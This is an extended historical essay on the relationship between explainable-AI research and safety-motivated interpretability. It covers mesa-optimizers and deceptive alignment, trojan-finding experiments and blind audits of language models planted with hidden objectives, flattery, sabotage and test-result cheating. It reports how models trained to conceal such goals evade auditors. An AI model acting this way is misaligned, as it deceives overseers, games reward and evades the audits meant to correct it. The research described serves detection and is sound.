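Several other people connected explanation research with safety in these years. Been Kim and Kush Varshney helped organize the 2016 workshop on interpretability where Lipton presented his paper and Goodman and Flaxman presented theirs. Adrian Weller, who joined the organizers in 2017, had received a 2015 grant from the institute for a project on AI agents that police one another. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, wrote her doctoral thesis at Harvard on interpretable models before joining DeepMind to work on AI safety. Amodei and colleagues thank her for detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*.

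In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney, a researcher at IBM, borrowed his approach from older branches of engineering. He defined safety as reducing both the risk of serious harm and the uncertainty about it. He counted interpretable models as a form of inherently safe design because people can see what a model relies on and remove anything that has no causal connection to the outcome. A hospital could have fixed the pneumonia model this way, by removing the link between asthma and low risk.

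In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A problem that can be stated completely, such as calculating a postal code from an address, needs no explanation. One of their examples of a problem that does was safety, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another was what they called mismatched objectives, as when a medical system optimizes patients' cholesterol without considering whether they will keep taking the medicine.

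"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) is the most direct link between the two literatures because it treats an unintended objective as a reason to want explanations. But the mismatch it describes is in the goal that people wrote down, so a developer could in principle find it by reading the training objective. A system may also learn a different goal from the one written down, which reading the objective would not reveal. The paper's proposed tests also focus on users. Two of its three types of evaluation use people, on either real or simplified tasks. The third uses a formal proxy, preferably one already validated in experiments with people.

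Amodei also spoke to explanation researchers. The program of a 2017 workshop on transparent and interpretable machine learning in safety-critical environments lists his talk as *Invited talk 6*.

### Auditing a model before release

Transparency, which had received one line in 2016, had a more secure place in safety research by 2018. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team divided technical AI safety into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in operation). They put interpretability under assurance, citing Doshi-Velez and Kim. Their example, however, was what MYCIN's developers had wanted, a medical system that explains its diagnosis so that a doctor can check the reasoning before approving it.

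Olah, who by then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, made a more distinctive argument. The fullest account of it is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, warned that the post was his interpretation, but Olah replied that it described his views fairly accurately. The post lists four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, starting with the most important.

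The first is auditing, in which developers would inspect what a system had learned before releasing it. If it had picked up a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Olah's team practiced with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The lender in the earlier example could audit its system to find out whether the system had learned to prevent defaults or to prevent anyone from recording them.

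Interpretability could also let developers design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah compared this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads, they will notice when a bridge is built without those calculations.

The third use is to give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. But training would then reward the model for looking right in the researchers' interface, so it might learn to look right without being right. The plagiarism problem is the same, except that it involves a report rather than an interface.

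Olah's last proposal was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and let people use that knowledge, without having the model act in the world. For example, a lender could train a network on old loans, find out what it had learned about why people default, and use those findings to write a lending policy. Olah thought systems that act for themselves would probably outcompete microscope AI, so he did not rely on this idea.

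According to Hubinger, Olah set a standard of faithfulness that few post-hoc methods tried to meet. Olah believed that researchers could eventually translate a whole network into code that people could understand, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. Hubinger contrasts this with the many interpretability methods that only approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah also expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, at least up to roughly human ability, because better networks would form clearer concepts. He had found the image network InceptionV1 more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet, though this was thin evidence for a claim about AI in general.

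Hubinger also acknowledged that auditing could help a great deal only if the system was not actively trying to deceive the tools. Yet many safety researchers wanted audits mainly because a system might try to do this.

### Critch's ratings

In November 2020, Critch, who had co-written MIRI's second agenda, published a post rating ten areas of AI research by how much they could help prevent human extinction. He gave interpretability 8 out of 10, his highest score. Learning people's preferences, a popular subject in alignment research, got 1. He thought interpretability had been very neglected in 2015 and somewhat less so by 2020.

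Accountability in machine learning also got 8, and fairness got 6. Critch worried about a single misaligned system, but also about societies in which many companies and governments use powerful AI, so he thought humanity's survival might depend on being able to hold institutions responsible. He presented the scores as his own subjective judgments, but they show that a researcher focused entirely on extinction could still consider the accountability tradition as useful as interpretability.

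### Whether the neglect was mutual

Until at least 2018, safety researchers and explanation researchers neglected each other's work about equally. Tomsett and colleagues cited a safety agenda once, in passing, and the best-known safety agenda had one line on transparency. The safety researchers' neglect is in one respect harder to excuse, because explanation researchers had never promised to find misaligned objectives, while safety researchers had identified the problem and then seldom asked whether looking inside a model could solve it.

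Early AI safety researchers had some reasons to work on problems other than interpretability. There were few of them, they had little money, and MIRI hoped to avoid opaque systems altogether. According to Hubinger, one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah believed very strong interpretability was possible at all. It would have made sense for a researcher who expected advanced networks to remain incomprehensible to work on something else.

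Even Olah's plans made little use of what explanation researchers had learned about people. He wanted to expand the field by recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists, who know how to study complicated natural systems. Hubinger's account does not mention specialists in human-computer interaction, although people who audit models also use explanations and can trust them too much.

In Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, Fern says that people want to know whether a system is "doing the right things for the right reasons", which is close to the question MIRI had quoted in 2013. By 2021, his team had asked people to find faults in an AI that played a strategy game, and had given them tools that showed the actions it had considered and the results it expected. Participants' success varied widely when they explored freely. They found far more faults,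 and more consistently, when they used similar tools and followed a structured procedure adapted from the reviews that soldiers hold after a mission.

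## Explanation methods and systems with hidden objectives

The game-playing AI that Fern's participants examined had no reason to hide its faults, and the researchers who supplied the tools wanted people to find them. Most explanation methods suit this kind of situation. They take three things for granted:

- The inputs that people choose to explain are the ones that matter.
- The model behaves the same way when someone is examining it.
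- Whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be true.

These assumptions usually hold when an engineer debugs her own image classifier. But any of them can fail even if every explanation is faithful to the model.

### One case in 100,000

Suppose a lender's neural network handles two million applications a year and badly misjudges one in 100,000 because of a rare combination of inputs. An auditor picks 1,000 decisions at random and gets a perfectly faithful explanation of each. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad case is

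1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In the other 99% of such audits, the auditor reads 1,000 true explanations of normal decisions and learns nothing about the fault, which affects about 20 applicants a year. For a 95% chance of including a bad case, the auditor would need about 300,000 explanations. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work.

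An auditor who suspects a particular fault can do much better by choosing cases that might trigger it, but can't do this for faults nobody has thought of. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that most explanation methods analyze how a model handles a given dataset, so they can only reveal how it responds to features in that data. A user who already has the data might learn as much by checking the model's answers directly.

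### Searching for planted faults

Casper and his colleagues tested how well such tools find faults by planting 12 faults in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each fault, known as a trojan, links a trigger to a wrong answer. The altered network labeled about 96% of pictures with a certain smiley-face patch as bullfrogs, and about 31% of pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

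They first tried 16 tools that produce heat maps, also called saliency maps. They made the task easy by using pictures that already contained the trigger, so a map only had to highlight it. Most of the tools struggled to do better than an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any information about the network.

Other tools construct new images that push the network toward a chosen answer, so the user doesn't need a picture that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools of this kind and two of their own on 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best tools did clearly better than guessing, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time. No tool worked for triggers that changed the style of a whole picture, such as giving it the texture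 of jellybeans. Images built to activate individual internal neurons were less useful than images built to produce the wrong answer.

Finding a real fault is probably harder than finding these trojans, because the participants chose from a list that included the right answer and trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. But the experiment covered only 12 faults, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating failure on it as strong evidence that a tool has no value.

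In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting near the output, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained a network on data with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the answers. Two simple methods, gradients and GradCAM, produced different maps after these changes. Guided Backpropagation, which makes sharp and attractive maps, produced almost the same map when the weights were random. A developer using it to look for a fault would have seen a convincing outline of the object whether or not the network had learned anything.

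*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* may have judged Guided Backpropagation too harshly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test result depends on the images used. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its map differed visibly from the map for a random network. In the original images, a single object may have dominated the map regardless of what the network had learned.

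### Cues that nobody warned the user about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a more ordinary fault, in which a model relies on an irrelevant cue. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted the network as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays made it place more than 85% of them in the youngest group, and as sound if no cue had this effect on more than 10%.

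Heat maps could reveal the flaw if the user already suspected the tag and looked at X-rays that had one. They were much less useful for a blurred background, which is harder to see. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network didn't use it, so a user looking for this flaw could easily have concluded that a sound network had it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew which irrelevant cues the model might rely on, and others did not. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

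| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for the importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the flawed model only if they had both a warning and the concept scores. The concept method requires the user to name the concepts to test, so someone must think of the right one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning. This is perhaps slightly harsh, because heat maps and concept scores did lower the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model at 4, but a middling rating is not enough for a hospital to keep a bad model out of use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022)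 proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and argues in its subtitle that some may be effective.

### When the supplier and the reader disagree

In these experiments, the researchers supplying the explanations had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such a situation cooperative, because everyone involved wants to understand the model. Debugging and scientific research are usually cooperative. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may want to contest it and the bank wants it to stand. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful in cooperative situations but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

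They start from the premise that people want explanations so they can decide whether to trust a system, contest a decision or get a better one next time. A false explanation serves none of these purposes. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to be honest, because they fear losing each other's trust. An applicant refused by a bank often deals with it only once, so the bank has less reason to tell her the truth.

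Bordt and his colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true explanation. Without one to check against, nobody can force the bank to be truthful. The earlier example in which SHAP had to divide a penalty of 0.5 between income and missed payments was a small case of this problem, and with dozens of inputs there are many more such choices. Bordt and his colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person. One method gave a large role to the first input, while another ranked the ninth input highest.

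A bank can influence an explanation without falsifying anything, by choosing the method, its settings, the people it compares the applicant with, and the exact form of the model. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the bank made these choices to get a convenient result. Since at least 2018, researchers have repeatedly shown that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Barocas and colleagues and Weller had already warned that companies could choose the explanations that suited them. Bordt and colleagues add that better methods may not solve the problem, because there is often no uniquely correct explanation for a regulator to demand. The Court of Justice later insisted on the procedure "actually applied", which would rule out a false account but probably not a true one chosen for convenience. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing the explanations would help much,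 since an examiner with enough access to check them could usually test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing outcomes for different groups. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give companies any discretion, it should forbid black boxes for these decisions and require models that people can read.

Their argument applies to explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data. It is weaker for counterfactuals than for rankings of inputs, because anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual.

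### Goals that training can produce by accident

Bordt and colleagues, like the accountability scholars, treated an organization as the party with something to hide. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* whether a trained model could have an objective of its own that conflicts with its makers' aims.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the purpose a system serves and the objective it pursues. A bottle cap serves to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A planning program does search: it compares possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on some objective. Training is also a search, for weights that perform well. They worry that this search might find a network that runs a search of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective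 it uses to score plans its mesa-objective.

Developers choose what training rewards but not the mesa-objective, which could be any objective that leads to good results during training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who can decide not to have children.

In their simplest example, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal would earn full reward. The difference would appear only if someone put the agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects. A heat map from training would highlight the red door in either case, so it would accurately show what the agent responded to but not which goal it had learned.

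This failure is accidental, and a varied enough set of mazes would expose it. Testing is less reliable if the system can anticipate the effects of training. Suppose an agent's objective is to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible, but the developers want it to reach corner A. There are five rounds, two for training and three for use. If the agent goes to B during training, the developers' procedure changes its objective to A for all later rounds. An agent that knows this can compare its options:

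- If it goes to B in training, it reaches B once.
- If it goes to A in both training rounds and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times.

The agent therefore does best by its own objective if it behaves as the developers want until training is over. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The advantage grows with more rounds of use, since an agent used 1,000 times after training would reach B 1,000 times instead of once.

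The argument for deceptive alignment requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the current round, to know roughly which behavior training rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues presented deceptive alignment as hypothetical and said that researchers understood very little about when mesa-optimizers would appear.

If such a system did exist, explanations of its behavior during testing could all be true and still be misleading about its later behavior. Hubinger and colleagues stressed that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs, so a method that examines only inputs and outputs cannot directly determine whether a system is one. They suggested that training might one day select models partly by their internals, but thought this was out of reach mainly because transparency methods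 were too limited. They also worried that such selection might require the training process to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers cannot easily test whether an audit would catch a naturally misaligned model, because they would need to know already that the model was misaligned. They can instead plant an objective in a model and ask others to find it. Olah's team did this on a small scale with image networks, and in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did it with a language model.

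Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Marks and colleagues taught their model to exploit a series of biases that reward models supposedly had. The biases were fictional, so a reviewer could not recognize them from the model's answers alone. The researchers also trained the model not to admit to exploiting them. In a baseline test, an open copy of the model admitted it in 0% of cases.

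Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the teams used behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, and success depended heavily on access to samples of that data. The team without access failed. This is encouraging for a company that audits its own model, but less so for an outside auditor, who may not see any training data.

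Four teams are too few to compare tools properly, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, therefore introduced AI agents that run such audits automatically and tested them on models including the one with the hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviors in each, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instill each behavior and two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one additional tool. Some of the average success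 rates were:

| Additional tool | Uses model internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words for the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

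None of the three best tools used the model's internals. Tools that did raised the average slightly for the models that were easiest to audit, from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse for models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, which breaks the assumption that a model acts the same when someone examines it. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, and no tool that used the models' internals helped. But when the agent could make the models write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker training against confession. The models kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic,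 which led the agent to test how the models treated people from different companies.

Auditors with good evidence did not always reach the right answer. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into patterns that people can label. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, this tool found patterns related to the problems' format. The auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar gaps with other tools, so an accurate account of a model's internals can still leave an auditor without a useful hypothesis. DARPA's evaluators were therefore right to test explanations together with the people who would use them, although they did not test whether those people could find a hidden objective.

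In a separate blind exercise, Anthropic gave five models to a human auditor and an automated agent. Anthropic had trained three of the models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, but generally not to do so elsewhere. It had not trained them to hide the sabotage, so the exercise tests only whether an audit works in basic cases.

All these audits share a weakness. People planted the behaviors with short additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. The agent in *AuditBench* was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. Barez and colleagues consider safety measures based on behavior unreliable against deceptive alignment, but they also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to fill the gap. The *AuditBench* results are a good reason to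 take that doubt seriously.

### Whether the omission was reasonable in 2016

A defender of explainable AI can fairly say that the classifiers of 2016 had no aims to hide. Hubinger and colleagues themselves write that image classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization. Neither a network that recognizes woodpeckers nor a credit-scoring model makes plans. It would have been strange to reject a heat map for a bird classifier because it could not reveal hidden objectives, especially when safety researchers had yet to work out in detail how a model might acquire an objective of its own.

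This defense applies to learned objectives but not to the other assumptions. A network with a trojan can pass every ordinary test and then fail when the trigger appears, even if it has no aims, and Casper and colleagues cite work from 2017 on planting such faults. Dishonest suppliers were an even older problem. By 2008, CompuCredit had hidden how it scored customers, and the accountability scholars had built their case on suspicion of companies like it. Researchers who cited the GDPR as a reason to explain decisions were therefore designing methods for situations where the supplier and the reader often disagreed.

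DARPA dealt with deliberate attacks in a separate program, GARD, which was a reasonable way to divide the work. But it was harder to justify offering explanations as grounds for trust without checking whether they could reveal a planted fault. Some explanation researchers started checking early. Been Kim, for example, helped organize the 2016 workshop on interpretability and co-wrote both the 2018 test of heat maps and the 2022 study of irrelevant cues.

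More work of this kind might not have produced tools that could find a hidden objective in a language model, since tools designed for that purpose still often fail. But researchers could already plant a known fault in the image classifiers of 2017 and test whether people could find it, and they could learn from the result without believing that the classifiers had goals.

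## How safety-motivated interpretability became a separate field, 2018 to 2026

Chris Olah's auditing game with altered image networks was a small piece of a project to work out what each part of a trained network does. The people on this project formed the core of what is now called mechanistic interpretability. They had their own publication venues and funders, and they judged their results without consulting users. But their later disputes were mostly with other researchers who studied model internals, so a disagreement over whom explanations should serve can explain only part of the split.

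### From Distill to Anthropic

Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, building tools to show what happens inside neural networks. He also helped found Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of technical ideas, according to the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. From 2017 Distill published his group's work on feature visualization, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic.

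Safety was one of his reasons, though he told 80,000 Hours that he was not very confident about what the safety problem was. He thought people who theorized about it in advance could easily go wrong, and he preferred to look at real systems. He was also curious. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it.

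Amodei, who left OpenAI with him, writes that the founders made interpretability a central part of Anthropic's direction and applied it to language models, although the research had begun with image models.

### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published the Circuits articles on Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. They described a network as a set of features, which are the things its neurons detect, joined into circuits by the weights between them. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), a call for research proposals that Olah wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a simple example from the image network InceptionV1. One neuron detects wheels, and a neuron in a later layer detects cars. The weights between them are positive only at the bottom of the area the car detector covers, because cars have wheels at the bottom.

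Researchers can make testable predictions from this account. If someone moved the positive weights to the top, for instance, the neuron should start to respond more strongly to upside-down cars. Olah's team understood the circuit for one group of neurons, which detect curves, well enough to write its weights by hand. This is a demanding test of faithfulness, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the account helpful.

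The curve circuit, the largest anyone had reverse-engineered by 2021, had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. Even in InceptionV1, researchers had covered only about 30% of the neurons.

Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Olah's call gives the example of an auditor looking for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor would probably conclude that the model is biased. The auditor would find it much harder to interpret a "wheel/female/tree" neuron that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

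One theory is that a network stores more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can represent them as three arrows 120 degrees apart on a plane whose axes are the two neurons. When one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along its arrow gives 1, and measuring along each of the others gives −0.5. If the next layer sets negative values to zero, only the right feature remains. The arrangement fails when all three features are equally present, because the arrows cancel out, but it works well if few features occur together. As a result, neither neuron stands for anything a person could name.

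### Induction heads step by step

In 2021 the group, now at Anthropic, turned to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. By 2022 Anthropic's researchers had described pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern, and called the second head in each pair an induction head.

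Suppose a letter begins "Harlow Bank regrets", and further down the model has just read "Harlow" again. To predict the next word, the pair works like this:

1. In an early layer, the first head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Bank" now carries the information that it came after "Harlow".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Harlow", with these records and finds a match at "Bank".
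3. The induction head copies "Bank" to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict "Bank" next.

Each earlier position gets a match score s, and the head divides its attention among the positions according to

attention to position i = exp(sᵢ) / sum of exp(s) over all positions

If there are ten positions, and "Bank" scores 6 while the other nine score 0, "Bank" gets 403/412, or 98%, of the attention. A researcher can test the account by switching off the first head. The records disappear, all ten scores drop to 0, and "Bank" gets only 10% of the attention. If the model still predicts "Bank" just as confidently, either the account is wrong or another part of the model performs the same function.

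A customer who wonders why the model wrote "Bank" doesn't need the account of the two heads. A heat map that highlights "Harlow Bank" in the first line would give her a true and sufficient reason. But the same map could fit a model that had memorized the bank's name in training or one that would copy any repeated pair of words. An engineer can use the account of the two heads to distinguish these models and to find which component to change. The account also applies to texts nobody has asked about, including repeated nonsense.

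The claim is still modest. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers now want an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. By that standard, someone would also have to show how the model detects repeated text and how it gets from attending to a word to predicting it. Even an inspector who fully understood how a model copies words would learn nothing about its objective.

### What "mechanistic" came to mean

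Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits articles. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he has confirmed more than once that he chose it to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods, whose heat maps other researchers were starting to distrust.

This contrast made sense in computer vision, which then dominated machine learning. Saphra counted citations in the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. More than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where language researchers publish. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency, so Olah's approach was new.

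In 2021 Olah's group published the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, which compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. People soon began to use the term more loosely, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it. In the strict sense, it covers research that identifies causes inside a network. Many people apply it to any study of a model's internals, and others to any work from the community around Olah's research. Some use it for all interpretability research.

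By 2022 the boundary between mechanistic interpretability and other interpretability research was already hard to define. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, wrote in a popular guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted as mechanistic the technique of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, but not the paper he credited with it. Gradient-based saliency methods have since returned as one of the field's tools, so the term "mechanistic interpretability" no longer marks the difference that Olah coined it for.

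### The clash over language models

Language researchers had been studying model internals since 2016, mainly to learn how networks handle grammar and meaning. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at ACL's conferences. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. These researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods but had many others. When Olah's group switched to language in 2021, its goals and methods continued those of this field, though many of the newcomers who followed did not know that.

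Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the language side, trace several popular techniques to earlier work:

| Technique in mechanistic interpretability | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior | Arithmetic on word vectors, from 2013 |
| Linear probes and the "logit lens", which read information out of a middle layer | Probing classifiers, from 2016 |
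| Activation patching, often credited to a 2022 paper | Two papers that applied it to neural networks in 2020 |
| Sparse autoencoders, popular from 2023 | Sparse encodings in language research, from 2018 |

Newcomers went beyond the old results. The work on induction heads, for example, was an advance because earlier studies had described predictable attention heads one at a time, while Anthropic's researchers explained how two of them interact. Barez and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders draw on decades of research on sparse coding, so language researchers had borrowed the idea too.

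More seriously, newcomers overlooked mistakes that others had already identified. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Its success suggests that the model represents that information, but may be weak evidence because the probe can learn the task by itself. By 2018 critics had noticed that some probes appeared to find more in random vectors than in trained ones. Language researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2023 one researcher joked that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a prominent new paper ignored about five years of this research on probes.

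Language researchers also missed mechanistic work. Until mid-2023 most of it appeared on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing it because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many language researchers did not know that the mechanistic community existed.

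### What two funders asked for

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, which financed much of the research on risks from advanced AI, invited proposals in four areas, including interpretability. Its staff feared, among other things, what Hubinger and colleagues had called deceptive alignment. Applicants had to explain how their project would help prevent such failures or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI takes most of humanity's influence over the future.

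DARPA had described a very different need in its 2016 announcement and in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) for applicants.

| | DARPA, 2016 | Open Philanthropy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | An end user who knows the subject but is not an AI expert | Auditors of trained models |
| Success | The explanation helps the user understand and manage the system | Researchers map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand |
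| Feared failure | Users cannot tell false alarms and mistakes from good advice | Problems nobody thought to test for, including a model that behaves well only during training |
| Required work | A model and a user interface, with equal weight | Methods that can find unanticipated algorithms in standard networks |
| Typical funding | $800,000 to $2 million per team per year | Up to $1 million per project over at most two years |

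An account of induction heads would have done well under Open Philanthropy's criteria but would have covered only half of what DARPA asked for, because it wasn't designed for a user. Oregon State's heat maps and reward bars fitted DARPA's program but did not map any parameters to an algorithm. The funders' goals thus shaped what researchers could get paid to do.

The details make the contrast less stark. DARPA told applicants that an explanation did not have to persuade users that it was correct, and that general research on trust between people and machines was out of scope. Its announcement also came five years earlier, when language models were far weaker.

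The safety funder drew on bias, a subject that explainable AI researchers knew well. Olah's evidence that his approach could reveal unanticipated problems came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Researchers had found neurons in it related to race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics. One neuron associated with Asian culture raised the probability of the caption "I feel pressured". In their call, Bergal and Beckstead treat bias as a stand-in for a much broader class of safety problems, chosen because people can study it in existing models.

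Open Philanthropy awarded the grants in April 2022. The total for all areas was about $14.5 million at first, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, and later $15.7 million. The five recipients that Open Philanthropy lists under interpretability all worked at universities. One was David Bau, whose earlier method, Network Dissection, matched units to a prepared list of concepts and had received DARPA money. Open Philanthropy's call asked for methods that did not assume in advance what a network computes, so Network Dissection would not have met it, but Bau was still able to win support from both funders.

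Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do interpretability research, write course materials and mentor newcomers. Geiger had co-written one of the two 2020 papers on activation patching, so AI safety funding was reaching researchers who had worked on model internals before the term "mechanistic interpretability" caught on.

### Why the fields separated

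The different goals of DARPA and the safety researchers explain the first break fairly well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions that have driven the research. Asking why a model made a particular decision led to saliency maps, SHAP and similar methods, while asking how a model solved a general class of problems led to circuits. A refused applicant or an intelligence analyst usually asks the first question. But the paper also places Network Dissection among the early answers to the second, so some people within explainable AI were already asking it.

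User-centered goals cannot explain the clash over language models, because BlackboxNLP's researchers were not building explanations for customers. Many of them would also have agreed with Olah about what counts as evidence.

Doubts about saliency heat maps helped Olah define his work by contrast, but they probably did not prompt it, since he was publishing feature visualizations in 2017, a year before the best-known test of the maps. The doubts also gave language researchers little reason to distance themselves from explainable AI, because they had never relied on heat maps as heavily.

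Larger models may have mattered more. Sharkey and colleagues say that networks such as Inception and GPT-3 inspired the study of mechanisms because they generalized so well. GPT-3 and its successors also made arguments about AI risk more urgent and drew newcomers into the field. Still, large language models gave both communities the same subject to study, which should have brought them closer.

Outside funding came too late to cause the original split. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had employed the people who did the early work, and the Circuits series had ended six months before Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. Grants and training programs later helped the new community grow quickly.

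The most convincing explanation for the second separation is who joined the field and where they shared their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many newcomers came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk. They read and wrote in the same forums as others with that concern, so they did not meet the researchers whose work they were repeating. The safety researchers' goals also contributed to the separation, but explainable AI's focus on users had little to do with it.

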